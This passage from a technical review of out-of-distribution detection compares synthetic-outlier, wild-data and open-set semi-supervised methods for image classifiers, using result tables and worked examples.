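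NPOS also changes the classification loss so that each class forms a tighter cluster. To separate the effect of this change from that of the new way of making outliers, Tao and colleagues gave VOS the same loss and called the result VOS+. They used each method to fine-tune CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and their captions, with 100 ImageNet classes as the known data. Average FPR95 was 15.1% for VOS+ and 5.8% for NPOS, which is good evidence that the new way of making outliers is better.

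But NPOS depends on the tighter clusters. With the ordinary classification loss, its FPR95 rose to 17.9%, the same as a nearest-neighbour score achieved on a plain fine-tuned classifier without any outliers. The paper's headline reduction, from 41.9% to 5.8%, is measured against the maximum softmax probability, and a better score alone would have achieved much of it.

The advantage was smaller with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. NPOS had an average FPR95 of 37.9%, compared with 41.3% for VOS+, but their AUROCs were almost equal, at 91.22% and 91.19%. On two of the four sets of unknowns, both consisting of scene photographs, NPOS accepted more unknowns than VOS+.

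### Dream-OOD: outliers as images

People cannot tell by looking at a feature vector whether it is a sensible outlier. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with Dream-OOD, which uses the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to turn outlier vectors into pictures.

"Dream the Impossible" first trains an image classifier to match its features to the vectors that Stable Diffusion uses for class names, so that a picture of a hen ends up near the vector for the word "hen". It then uses the NPOS procedure to find vectors at the edge of the hen pictures, adds noise to them, and puts the result where the vector for "hen" would normally go. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from it, usually of something strange and less like a hen. Finally, the method trains a classifier on these pictures with the VOS loss.

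The FPR95 results for 100 ImageNet classes show how much depends on the unknowns:

| Method | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | Places (scenes) | SUN (scenes) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no outliers | 32.5% | 50.8% | 47.6% | 63.8% | 48.7% |
| Nearest neighbours, no outliers | 28.7% | 65.8% | 58.1% | 12.9% | 41.4% |
| ReAct, no outliers | 22.4% | 45.1% | 37.9% | 59.3% | 41.2% |
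| VOS | 43.0% | 47.6% | 39.4% | 66.1% | 49.0% |
| NPOS | 53.8% | 59.7% | 53.5% | 9.0% | 44.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 24.1% | 39.9% | 36.9% | 54.0% | 38.8% |

Dream-OOD has the best average, 2.4 points better than ReAct, which only caps unusually large feature values in a trained classifier. VOS does no better on average than the energy score without outliers. It improves results on the scenes but worsens them on the other two sets. NPOS is excellent on textures but poor on plants and animals, and its average is worse than that of the nearest-neighbour score. The classifiers here were about 88% accurate, compared with 95% for the fine-tuned CLIP models, so feature quality may partly explain the contrast with the earlier NPOS result.

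Du and colleagues describe Dream-OOD as needing only the known data and the class names. But it uses Stable Diffusion, which was trained on about five billion captioned pictures, surely including many things outside the 100 known classes. Dream-OOD therefore saves the work of curating outliers but still benefits from a large collection of outside data.

### Newer ways of placing outliers

Later methods mostly change where they place the outliers. *BOOD* (2025) also generates pictures with a diffusion model. It starts from known features near the boundary between two classes and alters them until the classifier's decision changes. These pictures should be harder to tell from known data, and *BOOD* reports strong results on the common benchmarks. It also notes that the pictures may be poor if the known data differ greatly from the diffusion model's training data, that the classifier may misjudge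 whether an altered feature has crossed the boundary, and that the settings may be hard to tune.

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* creates outliers by moving features in the directions where known data vary least. A small step in such a direction can lead outside the known data, as a small change in the second feature did in the two-dimensional example. The method also controls the size of the step, so that the outliers are neither impossible nor too easy to separate from known data.

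*VMF-GOS* (2026) is designed for known data in which some classes have very few examples. It models only the direction of each feature vector, using a counterpart of the Gaussian for points on a sphere, and samples synthetic outliers from a low-likelihood ring around each class. It reports better detection on these unbalanced datasets than leading methods that train on real outlier images. That would reverse the 2018 finding that real outliers work better than synthetic ones, at least in this setting. But the method also introduces a new contrastive loss, so the synthetic outliers may not account for all of the improvement.

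### STUD: unknown objects from video

Road footage contains many unlabelled objects, such as billboards, trees and street lights. STUD (spatial-temporal unknown distillation) uses them to train a model to handle unknowns. For each known object in a frame, such as a car, it takes the candidate objects in three nearby frames and keeps those whose energy is between the 40th and 60th percentiles, because objects with low energy may be known and those with high energy may be plain background. It then averages their features, giving more weight to objects that differ more from the car. The average serves as an unknown in a loss much like that of VOS.

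With BDD-100k as the known data and COCO as the unknown, STUD lowered FPR95 to 52.2%, from 63.1% for the best earlier method in the comparison. When the known data came from Youtube-VIS, a collection of general videos, FPR95 on COCO fell only from 80.2% to 79.8%. Du and colleagues also repeated the noise test on BDD-100k and COCO. AUROC was 73.8% for the energy score without outliers, 83.6% with Gaussian noise as the unknown and 85.7% with STUD, so noise alone achieved more than four-fifths of STUD's gain.

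Video helped more than noise on a harder set of unknowns, from the driving dataset nuImages, where AUROC was 75.7% with STUD and 71.5% with noise. STUD still accepted 78% of those unknown objects at the usual threshold.

### Do points near the known data represent the unknown?

All these methods assume something about where unknowns will appear. Tao and colleagues state this assumption most precisely. They define the unknown distribution for training as the part of the known distribution where the density is below some level β, rescaled so that its total probability is 1. The model therefore learns to separate common known inputs from rare ones. This detects new classes only if their inputs also fall where known data are rare.

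Training on outliers should help a model reject unknowns it has never seen, because a boundary drawn tightly around the known data will exclude anything outside it, whether or not it resembles the outliers used in training. A house-number classifier trained with pictures of natural scenes as outliers learned to reject emojis, which shows that a model can generalise in this way. In Du's view, generating outliers automatically is also more feasible and flexible than extensive human annotation. It adds little to training time. STUD took 10.1 hours to train on BDD-100k, compared with 9.1 for a plain detector.

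The assumption fails for an unknown that falls inside a known cluster. A classifier of dogs and cats may learn features such as ear shape and muzzle length that separate the two well. A wolf has much the same values for these features as a dog. If the two have identical features, every score calculated from those features will also be identical, and no number of outliers around the dog cluster can separate them. (What can be proved about such cases is a separate question.)

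Virtual outliers in feature space do little to correct this, because they are not made from images and so the earlier layers cannot learn from them what a wolf looks like. Du and colleagues train the whole network while they make the outliers, so the features of known inputs can adapt, and NPOS is designed to make the clusters tighter. Tighter clusters leave less room for unknowns, but the network may still lose the differences between a dog and a wolf. Dream-OOD's outliers are pictures, so they pass through the whole network and can change every layer. But it generates them by moving away from known classes in a space that was trained on known labels and class names, so they may never contain the difference that matters.

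The opposite error is to treat known inputs as unknown. An overturned car is rare in the training data, but it is still a car. NPOS places its outliers around such unusual examples. It tries to avoid overlap with known inputs by keeping only the noisy copy farthest from the data. *OVOR* (2024), which applies the procedure to models that learn new classes in stages, points out that these outliers can still lie among the training samples. Their energy is then very far from the level the loss sets for outliers, so they have a large influence on training. This could cause false alarms on rare known inputs, which FPR95 would not reveal.

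The settings are also hard to choose in practice. In STUD, the weight β of the uncertainty loss was 0.05 for BDD-100k, which gave an FPR95 of 52.2% on COCO. A weight of 0.04 gave 59.5%, and 0.03 gave 63.5%, slightly worse than the best earlier method. The energy range mattered about as much. Using objects between the 60th and 80th percentiles instead of the 40th and 60th raised FPR95 to 62.3%. These comparisons used the same unknowns as the main results. A developer without labelled unknowns could not make them, and accuracy on known objects would be little help because it barely changed between settings.

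## What can unlabelled data from deployment add?

Wild data can contain real unknowns, which virtual outliers only imitate, and collecting it costs an operator little more than storing it. But most of the stored inputs are probably known, and nobody has labelled which ones are unknown.

### The mixture model

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, described such data with a formula from robust statistics, the study of estimation from contaminated samples:

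P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out.

Each wild input comes from the known distribution P_in with probability 1 − π, and from some unknown distribution P_out with probability π. This mixing proportion π is usually unknown during training. If π is 0.1, about 9,000 of 10,000 wild inputs are known and 1,000 are unknown.

The formula assumes that the known part of the wild data has the same distribution as the labelled training data, which rules out covariate shift. The unknowns that the system meets later can come from P_out or from a different distribution, since the formula makes no assumption about them. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested both cases.

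The simplest way to use wild data is to treat all of it as outliers and apply outlier exposure. But if π is 0.1, nine-tenths of these "outliers" are known inputs. One term of the loss then rewards confident predictions on known inputs, such as pictures of cats, while the other penalises them.

### WOODS

Katz-Samuels and colleagues proposed a method called WOODS, short for "wild OOD detection sans supervision". It trains a network to minimise the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts as known, under two conditions:

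- The detector rejects at most a share α of the labelled known inputs. They set α to 5%.
- The classification loss on the labelled known inputs stays below a limit τ, which they set to twice the loss of the classifier they started from.

If the detector accepts a share a of known inputs and a share u of unknown inputs, it accepts a share (1 − π)a + πu of the wild data. Once a has fallen to 95%, the first condition stops it falling further, so the total can shrink only if u does. If π is 0.1, the total is then 85.5% plus a tenth of u. A detector that accepts 90% of the wild data therefore accepts 45% of the unknowns, and one that accepts 86% accepts 5%. Training can reduce u without identifying any unknown inputs or knowing π.

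The same arithmetic shows why rare unknowns are difficult. Suppose the network has partly memorised the labelled images, so that it accepts 95% of them but only 94% of the known inputs in the wild data. If it accepts 90% of the wild data, u is 54% instead of 45%. A one-point error on known inputs therefore causes a nine-point error on unknown ones, and a smaller π would make that error larger.

In the main version of WOODS, the detector accepts an input if its energy is below zero. A count of accepted inputs gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so WOODS replaces it with a smooth S-shaped curve. It also turns each condition into a penalty. If c is the amount by which the model exceeds a limit, the penalty is λc + (β/2)c², which levels off once the model is comfortably within the limit. Training repeats three steps, a procedure known as the augmented Lagrangian method:

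1. Train the network for one pass through the data on the wild-data loss plus the two penalties.
2. Raise each λ in proportion to its c.
3. If c is still above a tolerance of 0.05, multiply that penalty's β by a fixed factor, such as 1.5.

For example, if the detector rejects 12% of the known inputs, c is 0.07. Both λ and β then keep increasing until the model is back within the tolerance.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues used a validation set that included unknown images from the same source as the unknowns in the wild data. To do the same, an operator would first have to label some unknowns.

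### SCONE: known classes that look different

The conditions in WOODS protect only known inputs that resemble the labelled ones. Suppose a model learned to recognise cars from daytime pictures, and its wild data include cars at night. WOODS can lower its objective by rejecting the cars at night along with the real unknowns, because no labelled picture stands in the way. SCONE, a 2023 method by Bai and colleagues, adds these inputs to the mixture:

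P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_in + π_c P_covariate + π_s P_semantic.

Here P_covariate supplies the covariate-shifted inputs and P_semantic supplies the new classes. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) describes SCONE as an extension of WOODS with an energy margin that stops the model from rejecting degraded images of known classes. WOODS requires the energy of most labelled inputs to be below zero. SCONE's margin pushes that energy well below zero, so a car at night can have a higher energy than a daytime car and still be accepted. An unknown that resembles a car might then be accepted too.

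### SAL

SAL ("separate and learn") sorts the wild data before it trains a detector. It comes from *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024), and Du later gave it a chapter of his thesis. The method has seven steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled known data.
2. For each labelled input, compute the gradient, which records how the loss would change with each of the network's weights. Average these gradients to get ḡ.
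3. Run the classifier on each wild input, treat the predicted class as if it were the true one, and compute the gradient gᵢ.
4. Subtract ḡ from every gᵢ and find the direction in which the results are most spread out. This is the top singular vector v, the vector of length 1 that maximises Σᵢ ⟨gᵢ − ḡ, v⟩².
5. Give each wild input the score τᵢ = ⟨gᵢ − ḡ, v⟩², its squared projection onto v.
6. Choose a threshold that about 95% of the labelled known inputs fall below. Every wild input above the threshold becomes a candidate outlier.
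7. Train a binary classifier to separate the labelled known inputs from the candidates, while continuing to train on the known classes.

In use, the binary classifier's output is the detection score. The following invented example of the filter uses gradients with only two components. For these six inputs, v is (0.8, 0.6).

| Wild input | gᵢ − ḡ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known | (0.3, 0) | 0.06 |
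| Known | (−0.3, 0) | 0.06 |
| Known | (0, 0.3) | 0.03 |
| Known | (0, −0.3) | 0.03 |
| Unknown | (4, 3) | 25 |
| Unknown | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 |

The large gradient of the first unknown determines v almost alone, so that input gets a very high score. The second unknown also has a larger gradient than any known input, but its gradient is at right angles to v, so it scores zero. Using several directions would catch it, but when Du and colleagues averaged the scores over as many as six singular vectors, detection got slightly worse with each vector they added.

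Gradients can reveal unknowns because they measure how unsure the classifier is. For the weights that connect a feature vector h to the logit of class k, the gradient is (pₖ − yₖ)h, where yₖ is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. For the predicted class, the factor pₖ − yₖ is −0.6 when the probability is 0.4, but only −0.01 when the probability is 0.99. Gradients in earlier layers depend on the same factors, so they also shrink as the prediction approaches certainty. The filter will therefore tend to miss unknowns that an ordinary classifier labels with great confidence, which are the ones that first motivated this research.

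The predicted labels are essential. When Du and colleagues replaced them with random ones, average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.88% to 57.39%. A random label is usually wrong even for a known input, so known inputs also get large gradients.

### How clean are the candidate outliers?

Du and colleagues measured the filter's errors with CIFAR-100 as the known data and Textures, a collection of surface patterns, as the unknown. At π = 0.1, the filter flagged 3.7% of the known inputs in the wild data and missed 30% of the unknown ones. Out of 10,000 wild inputs, it would flag 333 of the 9,000 known inputs and 700 of the 1,000 unknown ones. About a third of the inputs used as outliers to train the detector would therefore be known.

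The same calculation for other mixing proportions shows how strongly the purity of the candidates depends on π:

| π | Known inputs flagged | Unknown inputs missed | Candidates per 10,000 (known + unknown) | Share of candidates that are known | FPR95 of the final detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.1% | 37% | 295 + 315 | 48% | 5.77% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 30% | 333 + 700 | 32% | 5.73% |
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 22% | 360 + 1,560 | 19% | 5.71% |
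| 0.5 | 4.7% | 20% | 235 + 4,000 | 6% | 5.64% |
| 0.9 | 4.8% | 26% | 48 + 6,660 | 1% | 5.88% |

The final FPR95 barely changes, even when nearly half of the candidates are known. This is probably because the binary classifier also trains on 25,000 labelled known images, far more than the few hundred that the filter gets wrong. The classifier also makes up for the filter's misses. At π = 0.1, the filter missed 30% of the Textures images, but the trained classifier accepted fewer than 6% of new ones as known.

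The lowest π in these experiments is 0.05, and many deployed systems will receive unknown inputs less often. If π were 0.01 and the filter kept its error rates from the first row, it would flag about 307 known and 63 unknown inputs out of 10,000, so 83% of the candidates would be known.

The known inputs that the filter flags have unusual gradients, probably because they are hard to classify, so they are not a random sample either. The binary classifier then learns to treat them as unknown. This could harm rare but legitimate inputs, and as with virtual outliers, FPR95 would not measure that harm.

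### Results when the wild data contain the test unknowns

For their main experiment, Du and colleagues copied the design used for WOODS. They split the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images in half, kept the labels on one half and put the other half into the wild data. They took unknowns from five datasets: house numbers (SVHN), scenes (Places365), textures, and two versions of LSUN, another collection of scenes. For each dataset, they built a mixture with π = 0.1, trained a separate detector, and tested it on other images from the same dataset.

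| Method | Uses wild data | Average FPR95 | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 79.94% | 75.96% |
| KNN+ (nearest neighbours, with features trained to cluster) | No | 46.40% | 73.78% |
| ASH (alters the features of a trained classifier) | No | 42.81% | 75.96% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 18.89% | 71.65% |
| WOODS | Yes | 7.80% | 75.22% |
| SAL | Yes | 1.88% | 73.71% |

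The WOODS figure is for a variant with a small separate network for detection. The energy-based version had an average FPR95 of 11.53%. SAL was less accurate than methods that use no wild data, which Du and colleagues attribute to SAL having only half of the labelled images.

Places365 accounts for almost 90% of SAL's advantage over WOODS. On that dataset, FPR95 was 3.53% for SAL and 29.58% for WOODS. On SVHN and both versions of LSUN, WOODS's FPR95 was already close to zero.

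The wild-data detectors had an advantage over methods that use no wild data, because each had trained on a mixture that contained images from the dataset used to test it. Although about 90% of the images that outlier exposure treated as outliers were really known, this information helped it achieve less than half the error of ASH, which uses no wild data.

Du and colleagues also applied the filter score directly to the test images, without training the binary classifier. Average FPR95 was 33.58%, better than ASH but much worse than the 1.88% with the classifier. The filter mainly supplies examples for training the classifier, which then detects that kind of unknown precisely.

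### Results when the test unknowns come from elsewhere

Du and colleagues tested unseen unknowns with CIFAR-10 as the known data. The unknown part of the wild data now came from 300,000 random web images, a subset of the collection that Hendrycks and colleagues had used for outlier exposure. These are the FPR95 results, with KNN+ as a comparison that uses no wild data:

| Test unknowns | SAL, same dataset in the wild data | SAL, random web images in the wild data | KNN+, no wild data |
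|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.02% | 4.94% | 2.99% |
| Places365 | 2.57% | 14.76% | 24.69% |
| LSUN-Crop | 0.07% | 2.73% | 2.95% |
| LSUN-Resize | 0.01% | 3.46% | 11.22% |
| Textures | 0.90% | 11.60% | 9.65% |
| Average | 0.71% | 7.50% | 10.30% |

With unseen unknowns, SAL's average error is about ten times as high. Its lead over KNN+ is small, and KNN+ does better on house numbers and textures. The two SAL columns differ in training length as well as in the source of the unknowns, with 100 passes through the data for the first and 50 for the second. The random web images are also more varied than a single dataset, which makes them harder to learn. SAL had an FPR95 of 10.20% on random web images held back from the wild data, even though it was trained on other images from the same source.

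Results on CIFAR-100 were less encouraging. Katz-Samuels and colleagues trained the energy version of WOODS on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and the random web images, again with π = 0.1 and 50 passes. FPR95 was 71.67% on SVHN, 64.19% on Places365 and 61.38% on Textures. It averaged about 54% across the five datasets, compared with 11.53% when the wild data included the dataset being tested. The wild data did help, since the ordinary energy score averaged 72.12%, but ASH reached 42.81% without any wild data.

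Filtering the random images perfectly would not have closed the gap. When the mixture contained no known images (π = 1), WOODS still averaged about 47% on the five datasets, and outlier exposure averaged 45%. The gap remained because the network could learn only a limited amount about house numbers and textures from random images.

Even a small change in the unknowns between training and testing can matter. Du and colleagues tested this with two versions of Tiny ImageNet, one with cropped photographs and one with shrunken ones, using CIFAR-100 as the known data. A SAL detector trained on cropped unknowns accepted 43.11% of the shrunken ones as known, and one trained on shrunken unknowns accepted 19.30% of the cropped ones. TSL, an earlier method for unlabelled mixtures, did worse, accepting 57.52% and 29.48%.

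### Near unknowns

Near unknowns are harder to detect, even when the wild data contain them. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown data in both the wild mixture and the test, SAL had an FPR95 of 24.51%, compared with 38.92% for WOODS. When Du and colleagues used the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 as known and the other 50 as unknown, SAL had 29.71% and WOODS 41.28%. Both of SAL's figures are many times its headline result of 1.88%.

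Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LoD*, tested near unknowns more broadly. They used four open-set tasks in which known and unknown classes mostly come from the same collection, and put the unknown classes into the wild data. They ran the older methods from their released code and compared them with a method of their own, called LoD. These are the average FPR95 results:

| Method | π = 0.1 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.9 |
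|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 36.69% | 25.95% | 20.09% |
| Energy training with outliers | 44.86% | 24.70% | 16.32% |
| WOODS | 37.86% | 28.42% | 25.58% |
| SAL | 19.18% | 19.16% | 19.39% |
| LoD | 13.41% | 12.94% | 12.59% |

When unknowns make up 10% of the wild data (π = 0.1), SAL makes about half as many errors as the methods that do not filter, so it still beats WOODS when another group reruns the comparison. WOODS does no better than outlier exposure in the rerun, although it was far ahead on the standard tests. At π = 0.9, treating all wild data as outliers in the energy loss beats SAL, though with slightly lower accuracy on the known classes. Filtering is most useful when unknowns are a small part of the wild data, which is also the more realistic case.

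Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. On TinyImageNet at π = 0.1, SAL accepted 48.35% of the unknowns and LoD accepted 47.61%, even though the wild data contained those classes.

### Other ways to filter

LoD avoids SAL's threshold by labelling every wild input as one extra class and training a classifier on all the classes together. The loss stays higher for known inputs than for unknown ones, because the extra label is wrong for them and contradicts the many similar images that are labelled correctly. LoD averages each wild input's loss over the training run, divides the inputs into two clusters by this average, and treats the lower-loss cluster as the candidate outliers. It then trains a detector on them, much as SAL does.

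On the standard CIFAR-100 tests at π = 0.1, LoD had an average FPR95 of 1.63%, compared with 1.88% for SAL. The SAL figures match the published ones exactly, so Geng and colleagues apparently copied them instead of rerunning SAL. The clustering step always produces two groups, so it would find "outliers" even in wild data that contained none, a weakness these tests do not cover.

*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) filters with medians, which a minority of extreme values cannot shift very far. It computes the median of the wild gradients, component by component, and compares it with the average gradient of the known data. It then removes the inputs whose absence would bring the two closest together, and repeats this until removing more makes little difference. The removed inputs are the candidate outliers.

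Medix averaged an FPR95 of 5.42% on CIFAR-100 at π = 0.5, compared with 6.74% for WOODS. Abbas and colleagues write that it outperforms existing methods "across the board", but their main tables leave out SAL, which averaged 1.40% at the same π according to its own paper. They also chose Medix's settings to maximise detection performance, which requires examples of unknowns.

### An outside test on apple leaves

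Shah, an independent researcher, tried WOODS on a more practical task. The known data were photographs of apple leaves, with four disease classes and one healthy class. The wild data combined 1,505 unlabelled leaf images with 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a set chosen because ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel it with high confidence, so π was about 0.5. The test unknowns were images of cars, textures and flowers from datasets not used in the wild data.

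| Training | Examples of unknowns | FPR95, cars | FPR95, textures | FPR95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax classifier | None | 100.0% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | None | 90.4% | 66.0% | 74.5% |
| WOODS | Mixed with known images | 85.8% | 59.7% | 84.7% |
| Outlier exposure | Clean set | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy training with outliers | Clean set | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% |

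WOODS improved on the softmax classifier in all three tests. On cars and textures, it only slightly outdid the classifier with separate outputs, which was trained without any unknowns, and it did worse on flowers. Energy training used the same ImageNet-O pictures as WOODS, but without known images mixed in, and accepted far fewer unknowns than WOODS did. The pictures therefore contained useful information that WOODS did not extract from the mixture.

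Some of the trouble may come from the optimisation. In Shah's first attempts, the penalty weight β rose above 20 and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah stabilised training by cutting the learning rate for λ from 0.1 to 0.001, raising α from 5% to 10%, and adding a cap of 5 on β, which is not part of the original method. Shah had enough computing power for only a small search over settings, so WOODS might have done better with more tuning. Shah did not test SAL.

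## How does it differ from semi-supervised learning?

Semi-supervised learning also trains a model on labelled and unlabelled data together, but it uses the unlabelled inputs to classify the known classes better when labels are scarce. Wild-data methods use them to learn the boundary between the known classes and everything else. They therefore need unlabelled pictures of new classes, which don't help a semi-supervised classifier and can make it less accurate.

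### Pseudo-labelling and consistency training

Most deep semi-supervised methods add a loss on the unlabelled inputs to the usual classification loss. In pseudo-labelling, the network classifies an unlabelled image, and if the top probability exceeds a threshold such as 95%, the predicted class serves as the image's true label during training.

Consistency training trains the network to give similar predictions for an image x and an altered version x′, such as a shifted or noisy copy. If h(x) is the list of class probabilities, a common penalty is the squared distance ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖². If the network gives an image probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and a darkened copy 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the penalty is 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.0025 = 0.155. Training reduces this penalty without using the image's correct class. FixMatch, a widely used method from 2020, combines consistency training with pseudo-labelling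 by using a confident prediction on a lightly altered image as the label for a heavily altered version of the same image.

Semi-supervised learning can reduce error substantially. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) tested several methods on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and 41,000 unlabelled ones. Test error was 20.3% with the labelled images alone, 17.8% with pseudo-labelling and 13.1% with the best method, which combined consistency training with a penalty on unsure predictions. But a larger, carefully regularised network reached 13.4% without any unlabelled images, and the original network reached 12.1% when it was trained on ImageNet first. As in open-set recognition, weak baselines had made the specialised methods look better than they were.

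These methods depend on three assumptions:

- **Clusters.** Inputs of the same class form dense groups, so the boundary between classes should run through the sparse regions between them.
- **Smoothness.** A small change to an input does not change its class.
- **The same classes.** The unlabelled inputs belong to the classes in the labelled set.

Without suitable assumptions, unlabelled data may not help. *Don't fear the unlabelled* (2022) gives a one-dimensional example in which a network trained only on the labelled points learns the correct class probabilities, while pseudo-labelling gets them wrong over part of the range.

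Deployment violates the third assumption most directly. If unlabelled foxes fill the sparse region between cats and dogs, a boundary that avoids dense regions has to move, and it may then separate cats from dogs less accurately.

### What happens to an unlabelled fox

Consider an invented classifier of dogs, cats and horses that receives two unlabelled pictures of foxes:

| | Fox A | Fox B |
|---|---|---|
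| Logits for dog, cat and horse | 5, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Probability of "dog" | 97.6% | 66.5% |
| Pseudo-labelling with a 95% threshold | Trains on it as a dog | Leaves it out for now |
| WOODS | Pushes it towards rejection | Pushes it towards rejection |
| SAL | Small gradient, so the filter may miss it | Larger gradient, so a likelier candidate outlier |

Pseudo-labelling trains the model to classify fox A as "dog". The loss raises the logit for "dog" and lowers the other two, so the fox's top probability rises, and usually its negative energy does too. By both detection scores, the fox then looks more typical of the known data. Fox B has similar features, so its probability of "dog" will probably rise as well. Once that probability passes 95%, fox B also becomes a training example for "dog". Consistency training can have a similar effect without a threshold, because it trains the model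 to keep giving the same wrong answer when the picture changes.

WOODS pushes the model to reject both foxes, and labelled pictures counteract this only if the foxes' features are too close to a dog's. SAL's filter responds to uncertainty, so it may miss fox A, the picture that pseudo-labelling most readily assigns to a known class.

### What happens as the mismatch grows

Oliver and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises ten people's faces. A developer with few pictures of these people might add a large collection of unlabelled faces, almost none of which would show any of the ten.

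To measure the effect, they trained a classifier on the six animal classes of CIFAR-10, with 400 labelled images per class. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and they varied how many of those were among the six known classes, from all four to none. As the overlap shrank, adding the unlabelled images could make the classifier worse than training on the 2,400 labelled images alone. They did not retune the methods for these experiments, so better settings might have recovered some of the loss.

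Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*, measured more precisely the point at which unlabelled data stops helping. They used the same six CIFAR-10 classes with 20,000 unlabelled images, and six classes of handwritten digits with 60 labelled and 30,000 unlabelled images. In both experiments, when 40% of the unlabelled images came from unknown classes, many standard methods were already doing worse than the labels-only classifier.

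These experiments kept the unlabelled set at a fixed size, so adding unknown images meant removing known ones. He, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* that accuracy might fall because of the missing known images. This objection applies to the size of the decline, but it does not explain why a method would do worse than the labels-only classifier, which uses no unlabelled images.

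He and colleagues therefore kept the known unlabelled images fixed and only added unknown ones. With five known CIFAR-10 classes and 100 labels in total, they measured these accuracies on the known classes:

| Method | No unknown images | One-fifth of the unknown images | All of the unknown images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 61.7% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
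| FixMatch | 61.2% | 54.7% | 36.5% |
| FreeMatch (adaptive thresholds) | 76.0% | 72.3% | 44.0% |
| ICT (blends pairs of images) | 61.8% | 61.9% | 62.1% |
| UASD (designed for unknowns) | 61.8% | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| MTCF (designed for unknowns) | 77.2% | 74.3% | 69.2% |
| OpenMatch (designed for unknowns) | 71.3% | 60.6% | 47.3% |

Most methods in the table get worse when unknown classes are added, although the paper's abstract emphasises that these classes do not always do harm and sometimes help. The two steadiest methods, ICT and UASD, gain almost nothing from unlabelled data even without unknown classes. MTCF keeps a real advantage here, but with CIFAR-100 and 1,000 labels its accuracy was only 24.8% before any unknowns were added, compared with 42.2% for training on the labelled data alone.

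Unknown images sometimes improve accuracy. When the added images all came from one unknown class, FixMatch's accuracy ranged from 50.4% to 71.0% depending on the class, compared with 61.2% without unknowns. Most methods lost less accuracy when the unknown images were other CIFAR-10 classes than when they were handwritten digits. Near unknowns, such as these other classes, are harder for OOD detection, but they harm a semi-supervised classifier less, possibly because they share more useful features with the known classes.

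### Safe and open-set semi-supervised learning

*Safe* semi-supervised learning aims for a classifier that is no worse than one trained on the labelled data alone. *Open-set* semi-supervised learning usually also requires the model to recognise the unknown classes. The terms overlap, and *Diverse Teacher-Students for Deep Safe Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Mismatch* (2024) treats them as similar definitions of one scenario.

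Guo and colleagues proposed a safe method called DS3L, which learns how much weight to give each unlabelled image. Let ℓ be the classification loss, Ω the loss on unlabelled data and w(x; α) a weight computed by a small function with parameters α. For a given α, the classifier's parameters θ minimise

Σ over labelled (x, y) of ℓ(h(x; θ), y) + Σ over unlabelled x of w(x; α) · Ω(x; θ).

DS3L then adjusts α to lower the resulting classifier's loss on the labelled data. If learning from the foxes makes the classifier worse on labelled dogs, the foxes' weight should fall. In practice, DS3L alternates one step on θ with one step on α, which takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

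In Guo and colleagues' experiments, DS3L still outperformed a classifier trained only on the labelled images when more than 60% of the unlabelled images were unknown. On CIFAR-10, with 60% of the unlabelled images unknown, it also separated known from unknown unlabelled images with an AUROC of 89.5%, compared with 85.0% for the maximum softmax probability.

The DS3L paper describes the result as "never worse than learning from merely labeled data", but its theorem is about the average loss on the labelled training set. The paper defines the labels-only classifier as the one that minimises that loss, so DS3L can only tie with it. The theorem does not rule out lower accuracy on new images. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also points out that DS3L's alternating steps only approximately solve its nested problem.

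OpenMatch (2021) filters the unlabelled data instead of weighting it. It adds a yes-or-no classifier for each known class to FixMatch and uses these classifiers to keep probable unknowns out of the pseudo-labelled data. The classifiers can also reject unknowns when the model is in use. But the table from He and colleagues shows that, with 100 labels, accuracy fell steeply despite the filter.

According to *Diversify and Conquer* (2025), open-set methods trained with few labels discard so many known images that they do worse than ordinary semi-supervised methods that use every image. The paper proposes training several models and looking for unlabelled images on which they disagree, because a single model's uncertainty is unreliable when it has seen so few labels.

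In *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared the training gradient from each kind of unlabelled image with the gradient that correct labels would give. Unknown images mostly produced gradients at right angles to the correct one, which act like noise. Difficult known images with wrong labels often produced gradients in the opposite direction, which undo what the classifier has learned. If dogs are a known class and foxes are not, labelling a strange-looking dog "unknown" can therefore do more damage than accepting a fox as a known animal.

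Their remedy removes the opposing part of the gradient and leaves the image in the training set. If g_s is the gradient from the labelled data and g_u the one from the unlabelled data, then whenever ⟨g_u, g_s⟩ is negative they replace g_u with

g_u − (⟨g_u, g_s⟩ / ‖g_s‖²) · g_s.

For example, if g_s = (1, 0) and g_u = (−0.5, 1), the result is (0, 1), which removes the part of g_u that would have undone the labelled training and keeps the rest. Chen and colleagues report improvements to existing open-set methods in most settings. The guarantee covers only the loss on labelled data, one small training step at a time, so final accuracy on new images can still fall.

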